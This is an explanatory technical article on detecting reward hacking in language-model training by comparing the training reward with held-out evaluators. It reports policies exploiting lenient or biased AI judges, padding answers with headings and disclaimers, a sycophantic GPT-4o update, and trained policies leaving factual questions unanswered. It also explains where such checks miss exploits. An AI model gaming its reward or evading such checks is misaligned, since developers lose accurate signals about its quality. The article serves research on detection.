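# Detecting reward hacking by comparing the training reward with held-out evaluators

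## The training reward and the evaluators kept out of training

Comparing the training reward with held-out evaluators is a method for detecting reward hacking in language models. During reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, an automatic evaluator gives each one a score (the training reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the evaluator mistakenly gives a bad output a high score, the algorithm reinforces it just as it would a good one. A held-out evaluator, which has no influence on training, can score the same outputs. When the training reward rises far above the held-out score, the model may be exploiting its evaluator's errors instead of improving.

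The *policy* is the language model being trained. The *proxy* is the evaluator whose scores drive the training, and it stands in for a quality that developers cannot measure directly at scale. A *held-out evaluator* is a reward model, AI judge, test suite or person that scores the policy's outputs but supplies no training signal. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy's score by exploiting its errors or omissions instead of improving the output. Some authors use the term more broadly. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for reward-hacking detectors, also counts the exploitation of flaws in evaluations that have nothing to do with training.

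### From preference pairs to a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that returns a single number for a prompt and a response. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) summarizes the usual RLHF process. Developers fine-tune a language model on examples, sample pairs of responses from it, ask people which response in each pair they prefer, and train the reward model on these preferences. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to get higher scores from the reward model.

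The standard assumption about people's choices, the Bradley–Terry model, fits in one line:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

Here $r(A)$ is the reward model's score for response A, and the left side is the probability that a person prefers A to B. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing $-\log P$ over all the pairs. If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts an even split. If one leads by one point, the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer it, and a two-point lead raises this to 88%. Because the predictions depend only on the difference between scores, adding ten points to every score doesn't change them. Raw scores from two reward models are therefore not comparable until they are put on a common scale.

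The result is an imperfect copy of human judgement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that reward models at Anthropic misjudged badly. A user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other response is a fluent explanation with false details, including a total of 270 electors, which is the number needed to win out of 538. The reward models strongly preferred the fluent response. Researchers had written the example by hand, and Bai and colleagues suspect that it was unlike anything in the reward models' training data, which consisted of text from language models. But a policy can also start producing text unlike that data during training.

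### An AI judge with a rubric

Many recent training runs replace the reward model with an AI judge, a general-purpose language model instructed to grade responses. The instructions often contain a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), the judge receives the prompt, the response and one criterion, and answers True or False. If the answer is True, the response receives the criterion's weight as reward.

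*V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about images, divides the total by the sum of the weights, so that the score lies between 0 and 1:

$$R_{\text{rub}} = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weight of criterion $j$ is $w_j$, and $s_j$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the criteria with positive weights. Some criteria describe pitfalls, and a confirmed violation of such a criterion cancels the credit for everything else. The full reward also mixes in a second term for the final answer, which is either 1 or 0.

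Such a proxy can fail if the judge marks a criterion as met when it isn't, or if the rubric leaves out something that matters. In *V-Rubrics*, the judge receives the response and the criterion but not the image, so a false statement about the image lowers the rubric score only if a criterion covers it.

### How training raises the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the proxy scores them, and the algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make the better-scoring responses more probable. This cycle repeats thousands of times. The algorithm has no access to the reasons for a score, so if a phrase raises the score, the policy learns to use it more often, whether or not any reader would want it.

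*Best-of-n* sampling raises the proxy score without changing the policy, by drawing n outputs and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest. Like training, it optimizes for the proxy score, though more crudely, and it favors outputs that the proxy overrates as well as outputs that are good.

Researchers usually track the amount of this pressure through the *KL distance*, a measure of how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), for instance, treats it as the degree of optimization. Writing $\pi$ for the trained policy and $\pi_0$ for the starting one, the definition is

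$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The KL distance is the average, over outputs $y$ sampled from the trained policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become since the start of training. It is zero if the policy has not changed. For best-of-n, it depends only on n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives about 1.8 for the best of 16. A large KL distance means that the policy has changed a lot, for better or worse.

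Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL distance from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. This penalty can be very small. Bai and colleagues used a multiplier of 0.001 and the distance typically stayed below 100, so the penalty rarely exceeded 0.1. They thought it might be unnecessary.

### The gap, in a constructed example

The *gap* is the proxy's score minus the held-out evaluator's score for the same output, with both scores on the same scale. In an invented example, someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The proxy is an AI judge with a rubric of three criteria. The held-out evaluator is a different AI judge that has no rubric and grades from 0 to 1 how well the answer would serve the person who asked.

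| | Plain answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Two sentences that give the storage time | The same two sentences, plus four headings and a paragraph of general disclaimers |
| Gives a storage time (weight 5) | met | met |
| Has a clear structure (weight 3) | not met | met |
| Mentions relevant cautions (weight 2) | not met | met |
| Proxy's score | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Held-out evaluator's score | 0.7 | 0.7 |
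| Gap | −0.2 | +0.3 |

The padding adds no information about rice. A disclaimer advising the reader to consult a professional was enough for the proxy to mark "relevant cautions" as met. If the policy sometimes writes padded answers, reinforcement learning will make them more common, and after enough steps headings and disclaimers may appear in the answer to every question. The proxy's average then climbs from 0.5 towards 1.0 while the held-out evaluator's average stays at 0.7.

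The plain answer also has a gap, which is negative because the second judge gives short answers higher scores than the first does. So a gap means little without a baseline, and the useful measurement is the shift from −0.2 to +0.3. Reward model scores have no natural zero, so researchers have to construct the baseline. Bai and colleagues calculated each reward model's mean score on several thousand held-out samples and subtracted it from that model's scores. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

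The gap also doesn't show which evaluator is wrong, since readers may really like headings. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert defends style as something that people value and that is hard to separate from content. On his view, the second judge in the table might be undervaluing a clear layout. Someone would have to read the answers to find out.

The definition also requires the scores to be for the same output. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a training run on 402 prompts, split into training and validation sets, with an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria each. One AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, supplied the reward, and the average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third before it declined. To test whether the gain depended on that judge, the researchers generated new responses from the starting model and from the model at step 25,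 and graded them with GPT-5.4 mini. The result was in the same direction as the original scores. But the check changed both the responses and the judge, and the paper calls it inconclusive. If both judges had graded the same responses, any difference between their scores would have come from the judges.

### A flag on one output, or two curves over a run

Developers can compute the gap for a single output and flag the output if the gap is unusually large, for example to send it to an expert. They can also average both scores over many outputs at regular points in training and plot each average as a curve. The widening of the gap between the curves is the *divergence*.

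*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes runs that used a deliberately biased AI judge as the proxy, with a clean judge built on the same model for comparison. When the bias favoured certain wording or responses containing self-praise, the proxy's score kept climbing after a particular step while the clean judge's score fell or levelled off.

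The output-level flag and the run-level curves fail in different circumstances. The gap on a single output is noisy because any judge sometimes misreads a good answer. If this noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, a gap of 0.3 on one output is weak evidence of anything. An average over 400 outputs has a standard error of only 0.01 if the errors are independent, so a shift of 0.05 stands out clearly. But averaging can hide an exploit that works on only a few prompts. If the exploit works on 2% of prompts and widens the gap there by 0.5, the average moves by 0.01, which is too little to notice on a plot. Flags on individual outputs are more likely to catch it. Even when the curves clearly diverge, they don't show which outputs are responsible.

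If the held-out evaluator's score is still rising, only more slowly than the proxy's, the two scores are diverging but the policy is probably still improving. *Overoptimization* is the later stage, when the proxy's score still rises but true quality falls. Researchers can't measure true quality in most experiments, so they use a *gold score*, the score from whichever evaluator they treat as their best estimate of it. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as that evaluator, and they interpret the gap between the proxy and gold scores as the shortfall between predicted and actual reward.

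### Where the practice came from

The first comparisons of this kind for language models used people as the second evaluator. In 2020, a team at OpenAI used a reward model to train models to summarize text, varied the strength of the optimization, and compared the reward model's predictions with human labellers' preferences. Light optimization improved the summaries, but as optimization increased, the labellers' preferences fell further short of the predictions, until they liked the summaries less as the predicted preference rose.

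Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so Bai and colleagues looked for a check that needed no new labels. They followed supervised learning, where researchers routinely test a model on data held out from training. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. The policy was trained on rewards from the "train" reward model, while the "test" reward model scored it throughout training without affecting it.

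The experiment covered seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one version, all seven policies trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in the other, each trained against a reward model of its own size. Test reward models of all seven sizes then scored every policy, for 49 evaluations per version. In all cases, the training and test scores agreed closely early in training and later separated, with the test reward model giving the lower score. In the run discussed most closely, the agreement lasted for about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones, and policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the largest test reward model. Responses in these experiments were at most 32 tokens long, roughly two dozen words, so the 150,000 figure is weak evidence of when a gap would open in training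 on long answers.

Bai and colleagues read the separation as a sign that the policy had over-optimized against the train reward model. They did not regard the experiments as conclusive, because the two reward models might fail in the same places. Lambert's distinction between overfitting and over-optimization helps to show why. Overfitting is a failure to generalize to new data from the same task. In over-optimization, the policy does get better at the proxy's objective, even on fresh data, but that objective is the wrong one. A reward model trained on the other half of the data can expose quirks that the train reward model picked up from its own half. But if the human labellers as a group favoured confident answers over accurate ones, both reward models would learn that preference.

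The same project also compared the proxy with human preferences. Crowdworkers held conversations with snapshots of the policy from different points in training and chose between their replies. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings. One point of reward-model score corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The policies improved, but the reward model predicted significantly higher ratings than the crowdworkers' choices produced. Some of that gap came from a difference in the conversations rather than from exploitation. During training the policy wrote one reply at the end of an existing conversation, whereas in the crowdworkers' test the competing models had also written all the earlier replies. When the researchers used the reward model to score the crowdworkers' actual conversations, a significant part of the gap disappeared.

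A case from 2025 shows how the comparison can fail in a commercial product. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25 and withdrew it three days later because the model had begun to validate almost anything users told it. According to Lambert's account of the company's review, the training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the primary rewards. The new model did well on offline benchmarks, and users preferred it in A/B tests. Expert testers reported that it felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

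## Why optimization opens a gap between the two scores

A proxy that is right on average can still open a gap, because selecting for high scores favours the outputs it overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's worth wins and tends to overpay.

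### Selection on noise

Suppose that the proxy's score $S$ is the output's true quality $Q$ plus an error $Z$ that has nothing to do with quality. Both have normal distributions with a mean of zero. Gao and colleagues prove a formula for the expected quality of an output with score $s$, which in this case reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\text{Var}(Q) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

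The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts quality from the score. That slope is always the covariance of $Q$ and $S$ divided by the variance of $S$. Because the error is independent of quality, the covariance is $\text{Var}(Q)$, and the variance of the score is the sum of the variances of quality and error. If both are normally distributed, the line also gives the exact average quality at each score.

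If quality and error both have variance 1, the slope is one half. An output with a proxy score of 3 has an expected quality of 1.5, and the other 1.5 points are expected error. A held-out evaluator that measured quality perfectly would give such outputs 1.5 on average, so the gap would be 1.5. With a noisier proxy that has an error variance of 3, the same score would predict a quality of only 0.75.

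More optimization widens this gap, but it also improves the outputs. With both variances at 1, the output with the highest proxy score out of 16 has an average proxy score of about 2.5 and an average quality of 1.25. With 1,000 outputs, the averages are about 4.6 and 2.3, so the gap nearly doubles and quality rises by about one point.

A developer could remove this gap by halving every proxy score. The ranking of the outputs would stay the same, so best-of-n would pick the same ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which the proxy's score equals true quality plus a constant. The gap then equals the constant, but best-of-n does no harm because the proxy ranks outputs perfectly.

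In the noise model, expected quality always rises with the proxy's score. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall as the proxy's score rose in their experiments, and concluded that either the errors had a different distribution from the one the model assumes or something besides noise contributed to the fall.

### How quality can fall

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning changes which outputs the policy produces. In a simplified version of one training step, the algorithm multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is the proxy's score and $\eta$ is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average of any property $f$ of the outputs then changes by approximately

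$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f] \approx \eta\,\text{Cov}(f, r)$$

The covariance is taken over the policy's current outputs for the same prompt. If $f$ is quality, the formula implies that quality rises as long as better outputs tend to get higher scores. If $f$ is the proxy's error and the error is pure noise, the covariance equals the error's variance, which is always positive, so the gap widens at every step.

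The condition for rising quality can hold at the start of training and fail later, because the policy's outputs change. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The starting policy produces the first and second outputs 49% of the time each, and the third 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy's score is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that the third output has. If, for illustration, the feature's value is 1 in the third output and 0 in the others, the proxy's scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst output scores highest.

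The best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales. A smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimization.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Share of the worst output | Average proxy score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

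At first the policy mostly shifts probability from the second output to the first, which improves quality. Once the second output has almost disappeared, the policy can raise the score further only by replacing the first output with the third. The covariance between score and quality is positive for the starting policy and negative by the third row.

Ordinary testing of the proxy would not have revealed the problem. The proxy scores the better output higher in 92% of pairs of different outputs sampled from the starting policy, because the third output rarely appears. For the same reason, a reward model trained on such pairs would have few examples showing that the third output is bad.

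Gao and colleagues describe a more realistic version involving answer length. If longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, the reward model learns that length is good. The policy then writes answers longer than any in that data. Extra length no longer helps at that point, but the reward model's score keeps rising. They report seeing optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

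The early pattern can stop being a guide within 200 training steps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, used the covariance formula to predict how edits to a reward model would change the gap. They retrained copies of a reward model so that features such as headers and lists earned more or less reward, and computed their forecasts from samples taken before the new training began. Over the first 30 steps, the forecast ranking of the edits by their effect on the gap had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual ranking. By step 200 the ranking of these edits had reversed, but the order held for three real upgrades of the reward model.

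### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

These failures are instances of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues classify them using Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy.

Selection on noise is called *regressional* Goodhart. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when outputs leave the range where the proxy was reliable. Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart caused most of the decline in their gold scores.

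*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. A policy can then raise its score by padding its answers, which doesn't make them better. On a plot of the two scores, this would look much like selection on noise.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not expect this from their 2022 models, which they considered too weak for such strategies. They warned that their scaling laws might break down for stronger models, so applying the laws to current models is an extrapolation that may fail.

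### The 2022 measurements

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters and defined its score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

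With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy's score kept rising. The curves became simple when plotted against the square root of the KL distance, $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$. The gold score, measured from a starting value of zero, followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

for best-of-n, and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

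for reinforcement learning. In each formula, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimization pulls it back down. The proxy's score grew roughly in proportion to $d$, though no simple formula fitted it well. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and $\alpha$ as the contribution of noise, and $\beta$ mostly as the contribution of extremal Goodhart.

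The researchers chose these formulas by trying several, so a good fit to the same data would prove little. They settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, a KL distance of about 6. It then predicted the gold scores well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, a KL distance of about 10. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. The researchers checked that a fit to the early part of a run extended to the later part, but they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula. It also can't be right near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

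Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so they withstood more optimization. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, though for reinforcement learning a single value of $\alpha$ fit all sizes. This let the researchers predict the peak gold score from a proxy's size.

More training data also improved the proxy reward models, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made almost no difference, while training on 8,000 different ones clearly helped.

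The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much messier. In one of the paper's examples, a small proxy with 12 million parameters chose among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Answer chosen | Number of answers drawn | Proxy's score | Gold score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sponge | 10 | 0.23 | 0.48 | −0.25 |
| A description of a tornado | 100 | 0.90 | −0.34 | 1.23 |
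| A description of a pothole | 30,000 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The proxy happened to select the right answer from 10 draws but selected nonsense from 100, where the large gap between the two scores revealed the error. The pothole answer is also wrong, but the gold reward model rated it above the sponge answer. A developer who flagged outputs with a gap above 1 would have caught the tornado answer but missed the pothole answer.

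### Where the gold score peaks

The two formulas can be used to find the point at which more optimization starts to do harm. At the peak the slope of the gold score is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak lies at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}$$

and the gold score there is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, which gives

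$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

and a peak gold score of $\beta d$.

In an illustrative best-of-n example with invented coefficients $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ and a proxy score of exactly $1.1\,d$, the held-out score peaks at $d = 2$. This is a KL distance of 4, equivalent to choosing the best of about 148 outputs.

| Outputs drawn | KL distance | Proxy's score | Gold score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
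| 16 | 1.8 | 1.49 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.67 | 0.95 | 1.72 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.48 | 0.66 | 2.82 |

The gap widens from the first row to the last, so its size alone doesn't show where the gold score peaks. Before the peak, the gap grows more slowly than the proxy's score, because some of the proxy's gain is real, but afterward it grows faster. Between 148 and 1,000 outputs, for example, the proxy's score rises by 0.47 and the gap by 0.52. The gold score also declines slowly at first, falling by only 0.05 over this range, which would be hard to see with a noisy evaluator.

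For reinforcement learning, the peak is much harder to predict from estimated coefficients, because its location depends exponentially on their ratio. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, again invented values, the peak is at a KL distance of about 20. If $\beta$ is really 0.3, the peak is at about 106. For best-of-n, the same relative error in $\beta$ would move the peak in the table only from 4 to about 7.

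Developers also can't assume that a KL distance that is safe for best-of-n is safe for reinforcement learning, or the reverse. Best-of-n selects from samples of the starting policy, and its KL distance grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the one before, and without a penalty the distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL distance than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. The two methods looked more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning still started with a wider gap between the scores and reached a higher peak gold score.

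### Why the size of the gap does not measure harm

In the 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters trained against the same proxy. Both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap was almost the same for both policies, although the researchers had expected the larger one to exploit the proxy sooner. The larger policy wrote better answers from the start and improved less with training, so the size of the gap did not show how good a policy was or how much it had improved.

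They tested only two policy sizes, and later results are mixed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern with an AI judge as the proxy, where policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited a weak judge at comparable rates. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using AI judges that compared pairs of stories. When the judges reasoned in writing before each verdict, the gold rating peaked around step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy, around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter policy, and near the end of the run, at about step 460, for smaller policies. With judges that gave only a verdict, larger policies simply reached higher ratings.

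The early peak of the largest policy may not contradict the 2022 finding, because Gao and colleagues located the peak by KL distance and Raychev and colleagues located it by training step. If a larger policy covered the same KL distance in fewer steps, it would peak at an earlier step but not at a smaller distance. A step count that was safe for a small policy may therefore be too high for a large one.

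The second 2022 result is that a KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at any given KL distance but left its gold score at that distance unchanged, which widened the gap between the two. The penalty affected the gold score only by halting the policy earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run would have done. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

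If a penalty only affects how far along the curve a policy moves, loosening it should raise the gold score before the peak and lower it afterward. Later experiments fit that reading. Raychev and colleagues tried five strengths of a similar restraint and got the highest gold rating with the weakest, in runs that apparently ended before any serious decline. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning for 600 steps. The gold score dropped noticeably from its peak only when they loosened the penalty to a fifth of its usual weight, and that drop was just 0.07 standard deviations in a single exploratory run.

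That study also offers the clearest case of a wide gap with little measured loss. The researchers trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against reward models of similar size and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. By the end, 41% to 66% of the proxy's gain was unmatched by the gold score, depending on the combination of policy and proxy. Yet the gold score levelled off and never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Pure noise with the same variance as quality would also leave about half of the proxy's gain unmatched, while the outputs kept improving. Telling the cases apart requires looking at the gold curve itself. In one run it stopped rising at step 370, and almost all of the proxy's gain after that was unmatched.

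Training can go wrong even when the gold curve stays flat. Wang and colleagues tested the trained policies on separate factual questions, a kind that was rare among the ordinary prompts. Before training, the two starting policies left 10% and 21% of plain factual questions unanswered. After training against one of the proxies, they left 67% and 98% unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. The average gold score on ordinary prompts did not reveal this large change.

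### What later scaling laws add

The 2022 formulas describe how the gold score depends on KL distance for a given proxy. Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of data behind the proxy, but found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons in the proxy's training data and a KL distance of at most $K$, they find that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

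$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The argument assumes, for simplicity, that the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the starting policy's response probabilities are unrelated to quality. Two separate limits apply to any policy that learns from the comparisons.

The KL distance sets one limit on the gain, because a policy that stays close to an uninformed one can't concentrate much on the best responses. An inequality from information theory bounds the gain by $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$, and minimizing over $t$ gives a ceiling of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This accounts for the early part of the 2022 curves, where the gold score rises in proportion to $d$.

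The other limit comes from the data. A set of $M$ comparisons includes at most $2M$ different responses, and only a fraction $p$ of them are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response. So the policy can at most pick the best of about $2pM$ responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$.

Because of the logarithm, adding data helps only slowly. If the number of relevant comparisons goes from 1,000 to 2,000, the second ceiling rises by less than 5%. The result also suggests that the KL distance should grow in proportion to $\log M$. Stopping well short of that wastes information in the data, and going well beyond it risks overoptimization. For best-of-n, where the KL distance is close to $\log n - 1$, twice the data justifies at most about twice as many draws. The proofs leave a constant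 factor undetermined, so they show how the KL distance should grow with the data but not exactly where to stop.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the amount of data used to train a proxy reward model affects the highest gold score that best-of-n can reach with it. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the peak gold score for each proxy. For the smallest proxies, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for a straight line in $M$.

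The evidence is therefore strong that returns diminish sharply, but weaker for the exact formula, since plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% in the same test and fitted the smallest proxies slightly better when labels were noisy. The researchers also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. They optimized only by choosing among or reweighting responses from the starting policy, so the law remains untested for reinforcement learning, which can produce responses that the starting policy would almost never write.

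For one of their proofs, they construct an ideal proxy that scores each response by its expected quality given all the comparison data. Its average score equals average quality under any policy that relies on the same data, so on average it has no gap, however hard one optimizes. The halved scores in the noise example work the same way. But the ideal proxy contains limited information, and once optimization has used all of it, the quality of the selected outputs stops improving. A developer could therefore have a proxy with no gap and a policy that gains nothing from further optimization.

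True quality does not always rise and then fall as optimization increases. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Wang and colleagues found no decline under best-of-n up to n = 256. In their experiments, training the reward model on more data also reduced the unmatched share of the proxy's gain at n = 64, from 42% with 5,000 pairs to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. However, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes overoptimization in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, sometimes before the first pass through the data ends.

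### A reward model in the place of people

Gao and colleagues used the same kind of model, built on the same family of language models, for both the gold reward model and the proxies. They note that substantial correlation between reward models might make this synthetic setting unrepresentative. If the gold reward model shares some of the proxy's weaknesses, it will overrate some of the same bad outputs. The measured gap would then be too small, and the measured peak might come after people would have started to like the outputs less.

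Raychev and colleagues ran into a likely example. Their gold evaluator came from the same model family as their proxies and was trained on votes on stories posted to Reddit. In one run, when this evaluator rated the policy highest, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. Each story may have been good by itself, and an evaluator that is given only two stories for one prompt cannot detect the repetition, though a person reading a few dozen of them would have noticed it immediately.

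The rise and fall also occurs when the gold standard is not a reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it for best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where quality is measured by whether the final answer is correct. Accuracy rose and then fell as more answers were sampled. But most tasks for which developers need a reward model have no answer key.

Gao and colleagues also left out errors in the human labels. They cite an earlier experiment in which people compared clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover where it only appeared to grasp the ball, and the people watching approved.

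## What held-out judges have found in rubric-based training

When the proxy is an AI judge with a rubric, a second judge can grade the same criteria, and researchers can trace the gap between the judges' scores to the individual verdicts on which they disagree. Four studies published between May and August 2026 compare a training reward with another evaluator in this or a similar way. In two of them, at least some held-out judges come from a different developer than the proxy, whereas the 2022 gold reward model and proxies came from the same model family.

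### A weak training judge and a strong one

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports four main training runs. Researchers at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run took its reward from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another from a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's responses to 300 test prompts. These grades did not affect the training. The panel used the same rubrics and grading instructions as the training judge, so any gap between the panel's scores and the judge's came from their verdicts on the responses.

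The researchers had chosen the two training judges by comparing candidates' verdicts with the panel's majority verdicts on the untrained model's responses. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both fields, and GPT-4o-mini on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors were lenient. In science, 19.8% of its verdicts credited a criterion that the panel rejected, and only 4.4% rejected one that the panel credited. Reinforcement learning favors responses that benefit from lenient errors, so a lenient judge is easier to exploit than a strict judge with the same accuracy. Developers may still use the lenient judge because the strong one costs much more to run.

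With the weak judge, the proxy's score ended each run at or near its highest, but the panel's score had peaked much earlier. In the medical run, the panel's average rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. With the strong judge, the two scores stayed close throughout.

### The exploitation rate

The gap between two averages includes errors the training judge was already making before training began. To isolate what the policy is currently learning, the researchers look only at criteria for which it has just started to receive credit and count how many of these new credits the panel rejects.

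The calculation compares two successive checkpoints. For each criterion, let $N$ be 1 if the training judge marks it as met now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. Let $J$ be 1 if all three panel members say that the current response fails the criterion. With $w$ for the criterion's weight, the exploitation rate is

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

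where both sums run over all criteria of all test prompts. In an invented example with a single prompt, someone asks how to treat a sprained ankle.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel members who accept it at step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends rest | 5 | met | met | 3 |
| Says when to get an X-ray | 5 | not met | met | 3 |
| Says how long to ice the ankle and how often | 4 | not met | met | 0 |
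| Explains why compression helps | 3 | not met | met | 1 |
| Recommends raising the leg | 2 | met | not met | 0 |

The training judge's score rises from 7 to 17 out of 19. The judge newly credits three criteria, with a total weight of 12. The panel unanimously rejects only the one about icing, which has a weight of 4, so the exploitation rate is 4/12, or 33%. If two rejections were enough, the criterion about compression would also count and the rate would be 58%. The first and last rows don't affect the rate because the policy gained no credit there.

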